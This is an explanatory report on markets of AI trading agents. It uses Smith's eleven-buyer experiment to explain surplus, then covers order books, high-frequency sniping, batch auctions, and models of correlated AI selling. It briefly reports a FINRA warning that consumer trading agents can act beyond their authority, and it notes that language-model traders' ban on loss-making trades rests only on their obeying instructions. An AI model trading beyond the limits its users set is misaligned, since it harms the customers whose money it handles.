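# Markets of AI trading agents: how automated trading, allocation and coordination create value, and what the evidence shows

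## How a market creates value and what a trading agent does

A trading agent is software that decides by itself what to offer, accept or refuse in a market for a person or firm. Trading agents quote prices on stock exchanges, bid for advertising space on web pages, buy and sell electricity and, more recently, trade shares and shop for private customers. Some make a lot of money, but that doesn't show whether they are useful. An agent can profit by arranging a trade that would not otherwise have happened, or by getting a better price in one that would have happened anyway, in which case the other party pays for the gain. Telling these cases apart takes a few ideas from economics, which can be explained with a very small market.

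### Surplus in a market of eleven buyers and eleven sellers

The economist Vernon Smith described trading games that he ran during university classes in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). In the first game, he gave a card to each of eleven buyers and eleven sellers of an imaginary good. A buyer's card showed the most the buyer could pay for one unit (the valuation), and a seller's card showed the least the seller could accept (the cost). Valuations and costs both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25. Nobody saw anyone else's card, and each person could trade one unit per period.

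Suppose the $3.25 buyer buys from the $0.75 seller at a price p. The buyer gains 3.25 − p, the seller gains p − 0.75, and the two gains add up to $2.50 whatever p is. This sum, the buyer's valuation minus the seller's cost, is called the surplus of the trade, or the gains from trade. A market's surplus is the total over all its trades.

At the equilibrium price, buyers want as many units as sellers will supply. Here that price is $2.00, because six buyers have valuations of $2.00 or more and six sellers have costs of $2.00 or less. At $2.50, eight sellers would compete for four buyers, which would push the price down. At $1.50, eight buyers would compete for four sellers, which would push it up. The table pairs the buyer with the highest valuation with the seller with the lowest cost, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Any other pairing of the same six buyers and six sellers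 gives the same total, because the sum counts each valuation and each cost once.

| Trade | Buyer's valuation | Seller's cost | Surplus | Running total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 | $2.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 | $6.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $7.00 | 0.93 |
| 5 | $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 | $7.50 | 1.00 |
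| 6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 | $7.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | $1.75 | $2.25 | −$0.50 | $7.00 | 0.93 |

Allocative efficiency is the surplus a market achieves as a share of the maximum possible surplus, which is $7.50 here. Three trades between the three buyers with the highest values and the three sellers with the lowest costs yield $2.50 + $2.00 + $1.50 = $6.00, an efficiency of 0.80. These are only half of the equilibrium trades, so a market can have a fairly high efficiency even when many trades fail to happen.

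A high number of trades can also mislead. Smith pointed out that all eleven pairs could trade if the $3.25 buyer dealt with the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and so on down. Volume would be at its highest, but nobody would gain anything. The surplus also depends on who trades. If the $1.75 buyer gets a unit in place of the $2.25 buyer, there are still five worthwhile trades, but the surplus falls from $7.50 to $7.00.

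No participant knows that $2.00 is the equilibrium price, so the price has to come from the trading. Smith used a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both post prices and trade when the prices cross. The $2.50 buyer might open with a bid of $1.00 and the $1.50 seller with an offer at $3.60. Others improve on these until somebody accepts, and the two who traded then drop out until the next period. The theory doesn't guarantee that prices end up near $2.00. As Smith stressed, the cards only limit what can happen, and it takes an experiment to show how much of the $7.50 a given group of people or programs will collect.

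### The order book, the spread and liquidity

Electronic exchanges run the double auction with an order book, the list of all standing offers to buy and sell. Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, report that more than half of the world's financial markets use order books. A limit order names a price and waits in the book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades at once against the best orders waiting on the other side.

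In an example from Gould and colleagues, the highest price any buyer offers (the bid) is $1.50 and the lowest price any seller asks (the ask) is $1.53. The bid-ask spread is the gap, $0.03, and the mid price is $1.515. Someone who buys and immediately sells loses the three cents, so the spread is a cost of trading immediately. If a new buyer posts a limit order at $1.51, the spread shrinks to two cents and the next seller who trades immediately gets a cent more. The new buyer may save money by waiting but risks never trading.

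Large orders cost more than the spread. Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka (2010), in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, give the example of an order to buy 2,000 Microsoft shares at up to $24.08 each when the best ask is $24.069. The buyer gets the only 1,000 shares on offer at that price, then 500 at $24.07 and 200 at $24.08. The remaining 300 shares stay in the book as a new bid. The buyer pays an average of about $24.071 per share, and the best ask rises to $24.09.

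Liquidity is how cheaply and quickly one can trade without moving the price. Gould and colleagues draw on earlier work to describe three aspects of it: the cost of buying and then selling within a short time, the size of order the book can absorb, and how quickly prices recover after a shock that carried no news. A market can have a narrow spread and still be unable to absorb large orders.

Market makers supply much of the liquidity by standing ready both to buy and to sell, so a seller who arrives now need not wait ten minutes for a buyer. The spread pays them for this service and for the risks of getting stuck with unwanted shares and of trading with someone who knows something they don't. Kearns and colleagues argue that an order left waiting in the book can only help other traders, because it adds a price that they may take or ignore. This is true of any single order, but a program can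 cancel its orders within milliseconds, and orders that disappear just when others need them are less useful than they appeared.

Trading also brings new information into prices, a process called price discovery. If a few traders learn that a company's new drug works, they buy its shares until the cheap offers are gone and the price has risen. Fox and Haeberle (2017), in *Evaluating Stock-Trading Practices and Their Regulation*, measure the result by price accuracy, meaning how well a share's price predicts the cash that the company will generate. Company managers, takeover bidders and lenders use share prices to guide their decisions, so accuracy can matter beyond the exchange.

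### Three kinds of trading agent

**Programs with fixed rules.** A programmer writes a rule, and the program applies it to market data. One common type takes a pension fund's instruction to buy a million shares and splits it into small orders over the day, so that the fund does not buy at higher and higher prices in the order book as the Microsoft buyer did. Another type makes markets by posting a bid and an ask around the mid price and lowering both when it has bought too much. Both are algorithmic trading, because the program decides the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading is the branch that depends on reacting within milliseconds or less and holds positions briefly. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but they can go badly wrong in situations the programmer did not foresee.

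For **programs that learn by trial and error**, the designer supplies a set of possible actions, such as a range of prices, and a measure of reward, usually profit. The program tries actions, records what each one earned and increasingly chooses those that earned more. In Q-learning, a simple version, it keeps a running estimate of the payoff of each action in each situation. The designer doesn't write the strategy and may not know beforehand what it will be. Developers use these methods to build trading strategies, often training the program in a simulated market first. Economists use them to study what happens when competing sellers let software set their prices.

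**Language-model agents** make their decisions using a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which follows written instructions. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, put such agents into Smith's market of eleven buyers and eleven sellers. A standing instruction gives each agent its role, the market's rules and the goal of maximizing its profit. A round lasts up to 300 turns. At each turn, the software picks one agent at random and shows it its own valuation or cost, the best bid and ask, the history of offers in the market and a record of its own actions. The agent then names a price or passes. A bid at or above the best ask trades at once at the ask, a bid between the two becomes the new best bid, and the exchange rejects anything lower.

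Nobody tells the agents the equilibrium price, or how to weigh a bigger profit against the risk of not trading at all. Smith had told his students to trade at the number on their card, for no profit, rather than not trade. The two groups therefore had slightly different tasks, which matters for any comparison between them. The agents' instructions also forbid trades at a loss, but the exchange software does not block such trades, so the ban works only if the model follows its instructions.

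Language-model agents reached ordinary customers in 2026. In June, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase opened a service that lets ChatGPT or Claude trade and pay from a customer's account within limits the customer sets, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The same article reports a warning from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, that agents can act beyond their authority. In September, the broker Robinhood offered agents to millions of users, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). Some online shops accept shopping agents, while others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

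Different kinds of trading agents can also work together. For example, a language model may choose which share to buy, and a program with fixed rules may place the orders.

### Value created and value transferred

An agent creates value when it raises the total gain of everyone in the market, after costs. The simplest way to do this is to find trades that people would have missed, or to match people with better trading partners. In the eleven-buyer market, an agent that brings about the fourth and fifth trades adds $1.50 to the total gain.

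Lowering the cost of trading also creates value, though less than it may seem. Suppose each trade costs the pair $0.60 in time and effort. Only the first four pairs in the table will trade, and they keep $7.00 − $2.40 = $4.60. If an agent cuts the cost to $0.10, the fifth pair trades too, and the five pairs keep $7.50 − $0.50 = $7.00, a gain of $2.40. Now suppose the $0.60 is a fee paid to a middleman, and competition from an agent drives it down to $0.10. The traders again gain $2.40, but $1.90 of that comes from the middleman, so the only new value is the $0.50 from the fifth trade. Similarly, a narrower bid-ask spread is partly a saving for society and partly a loss of income for market makers.

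Some agents only move the price. If the price rises from $2.00 to $2.25, five buyers still want to buy, and if they trade with the five cheapest sellers, the surplus is still $7.50. But the sellers now get $5.00 of it instead of $3.75. An agent that bargains this well is worth paying for to a seller, but it adds nothing to the surplus. If buyers and sellers both buy equally good bargaining agents, the price may return to $2.00, and the cost of the agents would come out of the $7.50.

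Collusion, meaning sustained profits above the competitive level, transfers money from buyers to sellers and also reduces the total surplus. If the sellers hold the price at $2.75, three buyers remain, and the surplus is again $6.00 if the three cheapest sellers serve them. Compared with equilibrium, the sellers together gain $1.50 and the buyers lose $3.00, so the total surplus falls by $1.50.

Information is harder to classify because, when people can only trade what they already have, learning something early can make one person richer without making the community richer. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) imagines a community of identical people who each own claims to 200 units of next year's corn if the year is good, which has a 60 percent chance, and 80 units if it is bad. A claim to one unit in the good year trades for 0.30 units of today's corn, and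 a claim to one unit in the bad year trades for 0.50. One person secretly learns that the year will be good. She sells her 80 bad-year claims for 40 units of today's corn and uses it to buy 133 good-year claims, so she ends up with 333 units instead of 200. All of the extra corn comes from her neighbors. If everyone had heard the news at once, prices would have adjusted and each person would have kept 200 units.

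Public news can make the community better off once people can produce. Hirshleifer then let each person give up one unit of corn today for 2.5 extra units next year, to be received either if the year is good or if it is bad, but not both. At the old prices everyone invests for the bad year, because claims to corn in a bad year sell for more. Public news that the year will be good makes them all switch, and the community has more to eat. Secret news still does not help the community, because the informed person keeps investing for the bad year and sells the worthless claims to people who have not heard the news.

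Information in prices creates value when it reaches people in time for them to do something differently. Stiglitz (2014), in *Tapping the Brakes*, doubts that high-frequency trading meets this test. He argues that nobody's research or investment changes over such short spans, so one trader's gain is another's loss, and the contest is negative-sum because winning it uses up real resources. He adds that fast traders who detect what better-informed investors are doing take part of the reward for research, so less research gets done and prices become less accurate. Fox and Haeberle describe an opposite effect, in which a more liquid market encourages research by making it cheaper to trade on. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether fast programs mostly supply liquidity or mostly race to take it, which would have to be checked in trading records.

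An agent can also move resources to better uses. For example, it can charge a battery at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and sell the electricity in the evening, when people value it more. Fox and Haeberle make a similar case for stock markets, which can steer capital toward promising projects and spread risks among investors so that they are easier to bear. Against these benefits they count the equipment, buildings and skilled people that the market uses, since these could produce something else. They consider fairness separately. A transfer between traders leaves the total value unchanged, but people who think a market cheats them may stop using it.

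Researchers cannot add up the surplus from a day's trading on a real exchange, because there is no record of why each trader bought or sold, or what the shares were worth to them. They measure spreads, depth and the accuracy of prices instead. Stiglitz objects that these are intermediate variables, whose link to people's welfare has to be demonstrated in each case. In experiments such as Smith's, the experimenter sets every valuation and cost, and so can calculate exactly how much surplus the market failed to realize.

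## What economic models predict about gains, waste and instability

Economic models allow the same exact calculations as Smith's experiments, but their predictions are reliable only if their assumptions are. Most models of trading agents deal with one of three changes: agents make trades cheaper to arrange, they react faster than people, and large numbers of them may make the same decision at the same time. Cheaper trades should usually raise the surplus. Speed can waste money, and similar decisions can turn a modest fall in prices into a large one.

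### Cheaper search and bargaining

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why companies do so much work themselves when they could buy it from others. A buyer in a market has to learn prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the seller keeps to it, and economists call the costs of doing so transaction costs. A company does a job itself when that is cheaper than the market price plus the transaction costs.

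Suppose a bakery can deliver its own bread for $120 a day or hire an outside driver for $100. If finding and supervising a driver takes $30 of the owner's time each day, the bakery delivers its own bread. If an agent can do that work for $5, the driver costs $105 in total and the bakery saves $15 a day.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply Coase's argument to AI agents. Transaction costs come mostly from paperwork and conversation, which agents may soon handle very cheaply. The researchers therefore expect companies to change what they make themselves and what they buy. They also expect people to attempt things that weren't worth the trouble before, such as getting twenty quotes for a small repair. Agents should catch on first in markets where people already pay a human agent or use a large matching website, such as housing and jobs.

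People will use an agent if it decides better than they would, or if it decides slightly worse but saves a lot of effort. This makes the gains hard to measure. A shopper who saves three hours and ends up with a slightly worse gas grill may be better off, but purchase records would show only the worse grill.

Agents should also change bargaining. Standard models assume that both sides want to finish quickly because their time is valuable. An agent's scarce resource is computing power, so it can bargain with many sellers at once and continue for months. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating a rental for summer 2027 in January 2026. The renter may get a lower price, which is only a transfer from the landlord, or may find a more suitable house, which is a real gain. They add that if more computing power makes an agent perform better, the price of using one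 could rise with the value of the deal, which would make contests between agents more wasteful.

Another gain comes from agents correcting people's mistakes. Many people choose a phone contract that doesn't fit how they use their phone, and the phone company profits from it. An agent that picks the right contract removes this profit, which gives companies more reason to improve their products than to confuse customers. Agents could also make it practical to use better methods of matching people, such as deferred acceptance. In this method, each job seeker applies to their favorite employer, employers provisionally keep the best applicants, and those they reject apply to the next on their list. The result is stable, meaning that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Everyone has to rank a long list of options, which is tedious, but an agent could work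 out a person's ranking from a few paragraphs about what they want.

Cheaper trading also has drawbacks. Suppose that applying for a job takes $20 worth of effort and that an employer spends $5 reading each application. If fifty people apply, the employer spends $250. If agents cut the cost of applying to ten cents, a thousand people may apply, and the employer spends $5,000 to fill the same job. It still makes sense for each person to apply, because the employer pays for the reading. The employer can use an agent to read the applications, but applying no longer takes enough effort to show who really wants the job.

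Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion and expect websites to respond with fees and limits. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, already lets site owners charge agents for reading their pages. Economists call a charge equal to the harm someone does to others a Pigovian tax.

Sellers can also respond to agents by making prices harder to compare, for example by hiding fees or splitting a product into many confusing versions. Shahidi and colleagues call this price obfuscation. It takes effort on both sides and may offset some of the savings from easier search.

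AI shopping agents could push prices closer together or further apart. When shopping moved online, many economists expected sellers' prices to converge, but they mostly did not. One reason is that products differ. If searching is easy, a buyer can find the pair of shoes that fits perfectly, and may pay more for it than for an acceptable pair. An agent that knows its user's taste well could strengthen this effect. If it also tells sellers how much its user would pay, they can offer a discount to someone who would otherwise leave, which creates a trade, or raise the price for someone who would have bought anyway, which only moves money from buyer to seller. Shahidi and colleagues therefore leave open who will gain and whether prices will converge, and they call the net effect on welfare an empirical question.

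The argument depends on agents knowing what their users want and acting on it. This is easier for an agent representing a house seller, who mainly cares about the price and speed of the sale, than for one representing a buyer, who may care about many things, such as schools, noise and light. It also matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the shop or website provides. A website's own agent may work more smoothly there, but it can steer users toward whatever earns the website most. The chapter lists forces and their directions, but it has no equations or estimates of their sizes.

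### The race to cancel an old quote

Faster agents should make trading cheaper, since a market maker who can change a quote quickly runs less risk. But Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the design of today's exchanges makes speed costly for investors.

Their model assumes the easiest possible conditions for market makers. The true value of a share depends on a public signal, such as the price of a closely related contract in another city. Nobody has private information, and anyone can resell the share at its true value at no cost. The bid-ask spread still stays above zero, even though competition between market makers should eliminate it under these conditions.

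Suppose ten equally fast firms are watching a share worth 100.00, and one of them quotes a bid of 99.99 and an ask of 100.01. Then news raises the value to 100.05. The quoting firm sends a message to cancel its ask, and the other nine send messages to buy at 100.01. The exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so only the first one counts. The quoting firm has a one in ten chance of being first. Otherwise it sells a share worth 100.05 for 100.01, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 per share. Traders call buying at the outdated price sniping, and economists call the profit from it latency arbitrage.

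The quoting firm has to recover this loss from ordinary investors, who want to trade at once and so buy at 0.01 above the true value or sell at 0.01 below it. It must also earn as much as it would by sniping. Each of the nine snipers wins one race in ten and expects to make 0.004, so the quoting firm needs 0.036 + 0.004 = 0.040 from ordinary investors for each piece of news. Four investors paying 0.01 each are enough. If only one investor traded between pieces of news, the quoting firm would have to charge 0.025, and the ask would be 100.025.

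The number of firms doesn't change this sum. With a hundred firms, the quoting firm loses 99 races in 100 and expects to lose 0.0396, while a sniper expects to make 0.0004, and the two amounts again add up to 0.04. Faster equipment doesn't change it either. With ten firms, each still wins one race in ten if they all pay for a faster cable, but a firm that doesn't pay never wins. Every firm therefore buys the cable, although together they would be better off if none did. Firms keep joining the race until the cost of equipment uses up what sniping earns, so the extra money investors pay through the spread is spent on cables and antennas. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes the same result, in which competition between fast firms raised the speed needed to win the profits but did not remove them.

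Sniping raises trading costs more for large orders. Suppose the quoting firm offers two units, but only one investor in four wants the second. Snipers take both units whenever they win, so the second unit is as likely to be sniped as the first but earns only a quarter as much from investors. By the same arithmetic, the firm has to ask 100.025 for the second unit. Investors therefore face a thinner order book as well as a wider spread, even though nobody in the market has private information.

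### Clearing orders in batches

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive in that interval, finds the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer, and executes every trade at that price.

This ends the race for two reasons. First, being slightly faster rarely helps. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond behind its rivals still has time to cancel its quote unless the news comes in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand. Second, if an old quote does get caught, the snipers have to bid against each other for it. Suppose nine firms want a unit offered at 100.01 and worth 100.05. At any price below 100.05 there are more buyers than units, so the auction price rises to 100.05 and the quoting firm loses nothing. The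 firm no longer needs to charge investors to cover sniping losses, so the spread can shrink.

If the interval between auctions is long, the market's prices fall behind those of other markets, and if it is very short, some sniping remains. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the total cost as U-shaped, so an intermediate interval is best, and its length probably differs between securities.

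A more serious objection is to the assumption that all news is public, since real markets contain plenty of private information. When some investors know something that others do not, market makers in a batch auction can charge a markup and earn a profit even under perfect competition, and the auction may be no better than continuous trading. A small rule change that lets traders make their orders depend on how far demand exceeds supply removes this markup, but it also makes the auction harder to use.

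Batch auctions may also do little against other kinds of sniping. In *A Markov model of a limit order book* (2015), fast traders compete to pick off bids above a central price and asks below it, and their profits are only slightly lower in a batch market than in a continuous one. This doesn't contradict Budish and colleagues, because these snipers profit from investors who offer generous prices and don't need to hear news first. Competition between market makers narrows the spread in both types of market in the model.

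The race may also be less fierce than the model assumes. *To snipe or not to snipe, that is the question!* (2019) examines fast firms that dislike risk. As their dislike of risk grows, they go from always sniping, to sniping some of the time, to not sniping at all. Firms can also do better by informally agreeing to snipe less, as long as they can detect a firm that cheats. If real firms behave like this, investors lose less to sniping than the simple sum suggests. But competitors who cooperate on sniping could also start to cooperate on the prices they quote.

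The major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions by 2024, according to *Minimalist Market Design*. Several European venues hold periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, and the US exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes. An equal delay doesn't change who wins a race between two messages to the same exchange, but it gives the exchange time to update certain orders itself. Running batch auctions alongside a continuous market may be less effective than replacing it. In simulations where traders can choose between the two, slow traders are generally better off in the batch market, but fast traders follow them into whichever market they choose.

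### Private and social returns to speed

Unlike the race model, *Equilibrium fast trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) includes a benefit from speed, so spending on it is not necessarily wasted. Shares trade on many exchanges at once, and an investor with a fast connection is more likely to find an attractive quote before it disappears. Some trades then happen that would otherwise have failed, which raises the total gains from trade. But fast traders also receive information before slow ones, so whoever trades with them is more likely to get a bad deal, a problem economists call adverse selection.

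An invented example shows why institutions buy too much speed. Suppose a fast connection costs an institution $3 million. It brings in $2 million from trades that would not otherwise have happened and $4 million at the expense of slower traders. The institution makes a $3 million profit, so it buys the connection. Society gains only the $2 million, so it loses $1 million after the cost of the connection. A Pigovian tax of $4 million, equal to the harm to slower traders, would turn the institution's profit into a $1 million loss, and it would not buy. If the connection cost only $1 million, the institution would still buy it after paying the tax, and society would be $1 million better off.

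Investment in speed by some traders can also push others to invest. In an earlier version of *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, Biais and colleagues show that institutions may invest in waves just to keep up with each other. In the model in their 2020 slides, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, each new fast trader makes orders move prices more, which hurts everyone else in the market. When many traders are already fast, this hurts the slow ones most, so being slow becomes less and less attractive. For some parameter values, the market can remain either all slow or all fast. Whether it ends up fast may then depend as much on where it started as on whether speed is worth the money.

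Biais and colleagues find that a complete ban on fast trading is worse than offering two types of market, one that accepts fast traders and one that excludes them. Total welfare is highest with a single type of market, where fast and slow traders meet, and a Pigovian tax on speed. The tax keeps the useful searches and discourages purchases of speed that mainly take money from others. To set it, a regulator would have to know how much harm each connection does, which exchange records don't show directly. Batch auctions need no such estimate, but they don't charge fast traders for the other ways they can hurt slow ones.

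### When many agents react to the same signals

A tax on speed or a batch auction would do little if millions of agents decided to sell in the same week. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models this problem in a market for a single risky asset. Some institutions rely on AI systems that learned from similar data, so their estimates of the asset's value share an error. If that error makes the estimates too low, these institutions all sell and the price falls. The lower price then damages the asset itself, for example because a company whose shares have fallen may have to pay more to borrow. The AI systems learn from the new data and lower their estimates, and the institutions sell again.

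If each round is a fraction r of the one before, an initial fall of $1.00 leads to a total fall of 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.3, the further falls are $0.30, $0.09, $0.027 and so on, and the total is $1.43. With r = 0.5 the fall doubles, and if r reached 1 it would never stop. Meng and Chen give the formula

r = φρβ / λ′

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, and ρ measures how similar their signals are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The feedback term β is the fraction of a gap between price and value that passes into the value in the next period. The last term, λ′, measures how far an order moves the price. If β is zero, so is r. Shared errors still make prices noisier in that case, but they don't set off further rounds.

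Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make losses in a crash 18 to 54 percent larger than without AI. The three estimates multiply to about 0.12, so λ′ would have to lie between roughly 0.34 and 0.78 to produce that range of r, and the size of the effect depends heavily on λ′. β is the weakest estimate. Meng and Chen infer it from how long gaps between a share's price and analysts' forecasts last. A gap may close because the price changed the company's prospects or because analysts were slow to notice what the price already reflected. Only the first counts as feedback, and the method cannot separate the two.

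The role of λ′ is also puzzling. In the model, more AI trading lowers λ′, because market makers can partly predict orders that share a common signal, and a lower λ′ raises r. Meng and Chen say this makes the market thinner, but they define λ as the inverse of market depth, so a lower value should mean a deeper market. A given sale would then move the price less, which should weaken the chain of selling. The prediction that risk rises at an increasing rate as AI spreads depends on this step, so it deserves less confidence than the basic multiplier.

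Meng and Chen use the quarterly holdings reports of large US investment managers as evidence that institutions are becoming more alike. The average similarity between two managers' portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022. The overlap between their ten largest holdings rose from 38 to 52 percent. They test whether index tracking or a shared preference for very large companies could explain the trend, but concede that their tests can't exclude every other cause. Quarterly data also can't show whether AI systems sell together within a day or an hour.

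The model includes two more reasons why managers might get stuck with similar systems. First, managers may lose their jobs if they depart from what others are doing and then perform badly, and a slight increase in this pressure can tip a whole industry into adopting AI. Second, managers' own skills fade from lack of use, which makes it harder to go back to working without AI. In the simulation, the industry takes about eight years to become uniform and more than fifteen to become diverse again.

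Meng and Chen recommend limits on how similar AI systems may be, and rules that keep people involved in decisions. In their simulations, capping institutions' reliance on AI reduces volatility by 26 percent. Cutting ρ from 0.7 to 0.3, with some adjustment in adoption, lowers the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08. Slowing trading makes matters worse, because fast AI traders withdraw and slower traders can't replace them. Slowing markets to solve two problems at once could therefore backfire, although the simulated delay is cruder than a batch auction.

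### Automated advisers and the floor on diversity

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about remedies. In its model, AI agents invest clients' savings in twenty large US companies, whose daily returns are taken from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms a view of the companies, adjusts the client's portfolio and places the orders at once. The agents also apply automatic risk rules every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30 percent sell half of the client's shares when the portfolio has fallen more than 15 percent from its peak.

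Kohli first asks how many independent investors such agents amount to. A view has a part that all AI models share, a part that depends on the provider, and a part that reflects the client's own situation. As the number of clients grows, the effective number of independent investors approaches

1 / [(1 − h)(ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that is specific to the client, which Kohli sets at 0.4. Of the rest, a share ρₓ = 0.48 is common to all providers. H measures concentration as the sum of the squared market shares. One provider accounted for 80.5 percent of chatbot use in September 2026, which gives H = 0.66. The result is 1/(0.6 × 0.82), or about 2.0, so millions of clients have only as much variety of opinion as two people. If thousands of tiny providers replaced the dominant one, H would fall almost to zero, but the result would rise only to 3.5 because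 the providers' models would still have so much in common.

Kohli then derives a multiplier of the same form as Meng and Chen's, 1/(1 − κ), but the amplification comes from selling rules instead of feedback on company value. The loop gain κ is πελα/D, where π is the share of the agents' money that follows a risk rule, ε is how much the rule sells for a given fall in price, λ is the effect of orders on prices, α is the agents' share of the whole market and D is the depth of the market. At κ = 0.5 an initial fall doubles, and at 0.8 it becomes five times as large. A rule that cuts holdings by $3 for every $1 lost has to sell only $2 of shares, because the fall in price has already reduced the holdings by $1.

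The multiplier matters little in the full simulation. Real orders move prices roughly in proportion to the square root of their size, not in direct proportion as the formula assumes, so a chain of sales weakens as it goes on. Even in a test with directly proportional price effects, risk rules for every agent and agents holding up to 20 percent of the market, Kohli estimates a κ of only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6 percent larger.

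Agents cause trouble mainly because they all start selling together. Kohli measures this by the five-day market drop that the agents' own trading causes, and reports the size that is exceeded 1 percent of the time. It is 62 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when agents hold 1 percent of the market, 141 at 5 percent and 216 at 15 percent. These figures are 1.47 to 1.90 times those for automated advisers that hold the same views but review each client once a month. Ordinary volatility hardly changes, at 19.5 percent a year without agents and 19.7 percent when they hold 15 percent of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the problem.

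Kohli tested several remedies with agents holding 5 percent of the market. The table shows how each one affected these drops and clients' risk-adjusted yearly returns.

| Remedy | Change in agent-driven drop | Change in clients' risk-adjusted return, basis points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally large AI providers | 0% (±5) | +3 (±22) |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) | +41 (±13) |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's views | +12% (±4) | −226 (±26) |
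| Orders spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +40 (±13) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) | −2 (±28) |
| Limit on agents' daily orders when their trading is heavy | −35% (±4) | 0 (±21) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) | +36 (±34) |

Adding more providers doesn't help, because the agents' views mostly move money from one company to another. If everyone's agent prefers the same bank to the same carmaker, the bank's shares rise and the carmaker's fall, but the market as a whole barely moves. The risk rules, by contrast, move everyone from shares into cash. The best remedy depends on the rule. For rules that respond to volatility, varying the settings reduced the drop by 65 percent, and slower selling reduced it by 19 percent. For rules that respond to losses, slower selling reduced the drop by 34 percent, and varying the settings reduced it by 8 percent,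 which could be chance.

Diversity among providers protects against an error by a single provider. Kohli simulated a five-day burst of false bad news that reached only the clients of the largest provider. The market fell by up to 105 basis points when 80 percent of agents relied on that provider, and by 19 when there were ten equal providers. If the false news reached all providers, the market fell by more than 120 basis points in both cases.

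The disagreement with Meng and Chen therefore comes largely from how the models are built. With a single asset, agents that share a pessimistic view can only sell that asset, so their shared view must lower the whole market. With twenty companies, they can sell one and buy another. Kohli's agents also have a fixed target, between 30 and 90 percent, for the portion of each client's money held in shares, and their views normally cause only small departures from it. Shared views would be far more dangerous if agents advised clients to move all their savings into cash. Records of whether AI-advised clients switch between shares or leave the market in a bad week would show which model is more realistic.

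Kohli's remedies reduced the drops by 59 to 70 percent under fourteen other sets of assumptions, but some assumptions stayed the same throughout. The simulated agents follow fixed formulas, not the reasoning of a language model. The model also leaves out bargain hunters, who would soften the drops by buying when agents push prices too low, and fast traders, who could deepen them by anticipating the agents' sales and selling first.

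## Laboratory markets in which software agents trade with each other

In a laboratory market, the researcher sets the valuations and costs, as in an economic model, but the traders choose the prices. The traders can be students, simple programs or language models, all trading under much the same rules. For example, both people and language models have traded in Smith's market of eleven buyers and eleven sellers.

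### Smith's students find the price

Smith's students raised their hands and called out bids and offers for five to ten minutes. The market then closed and reopened with the same cards, and everyone again wanted to trade one unit. In the first test, the opening trade was at $1.70. Prices averaged $1.80 in the first period, $1.86 in the second, and $2.02 or $2.03 in the other three, which was within three cents of the equilibrium price.

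Smith measured how closely prices cluster around the equilibrium price of $2.00. He calculated their standard deviation from $2.00, rather than from their own average, and expressed it as a percentage of $2.00. For example, one trade at $1.90 and another at $2.10 give a price dispersion of 5%. Price dispersion fell from 11.8% in the first period to 3.5% in the fifth.

He also counted trades by people who would not trade at equilibrium, that is, buyers with valuations below $2.00 and sellers with costs above it. These counts are enough to calculate the efficiency of the last two periods. In the fifth, six pairs traded and none of these people took part, so the traders earned the full $7.50 surplus. In the fourth, one such buyer and one such seller traded. Since every price in the test was between $1.70 and $2.25, they must have been the $1.75 buyer and the $2.25 seller, so the surplus was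 $7.00 and the efficiency was 0.93.

Prices approached the equilibrium in most of Smith's ten tests. When every seller had the same cost, $3.10, the price instead settled about $0.20 higher, because sellers gained nothing at $3.10 and held out together for more. Smith then repeated the test with the same cards and cash payments, including about five cents for making a trade, and by the third period every trade took place at $3.10. In another test, only sellers could name prices. The first buyers overpaid and then refused high offers, and prices stayed below the equilibrium until Smith let buyers make bids as well. He concluded that even a small market tends toward equilibrium if all quotes and trades are public and the traders don't collude.

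### Programs that bid at random

Smith's tests don't show whether the results came from the students' skill or from the rules of the double auction. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder separated the two by replacing the traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that name prices at random. According to Ladley's review of this research, they compared the programs with graduate business students in markets of twelve traders.

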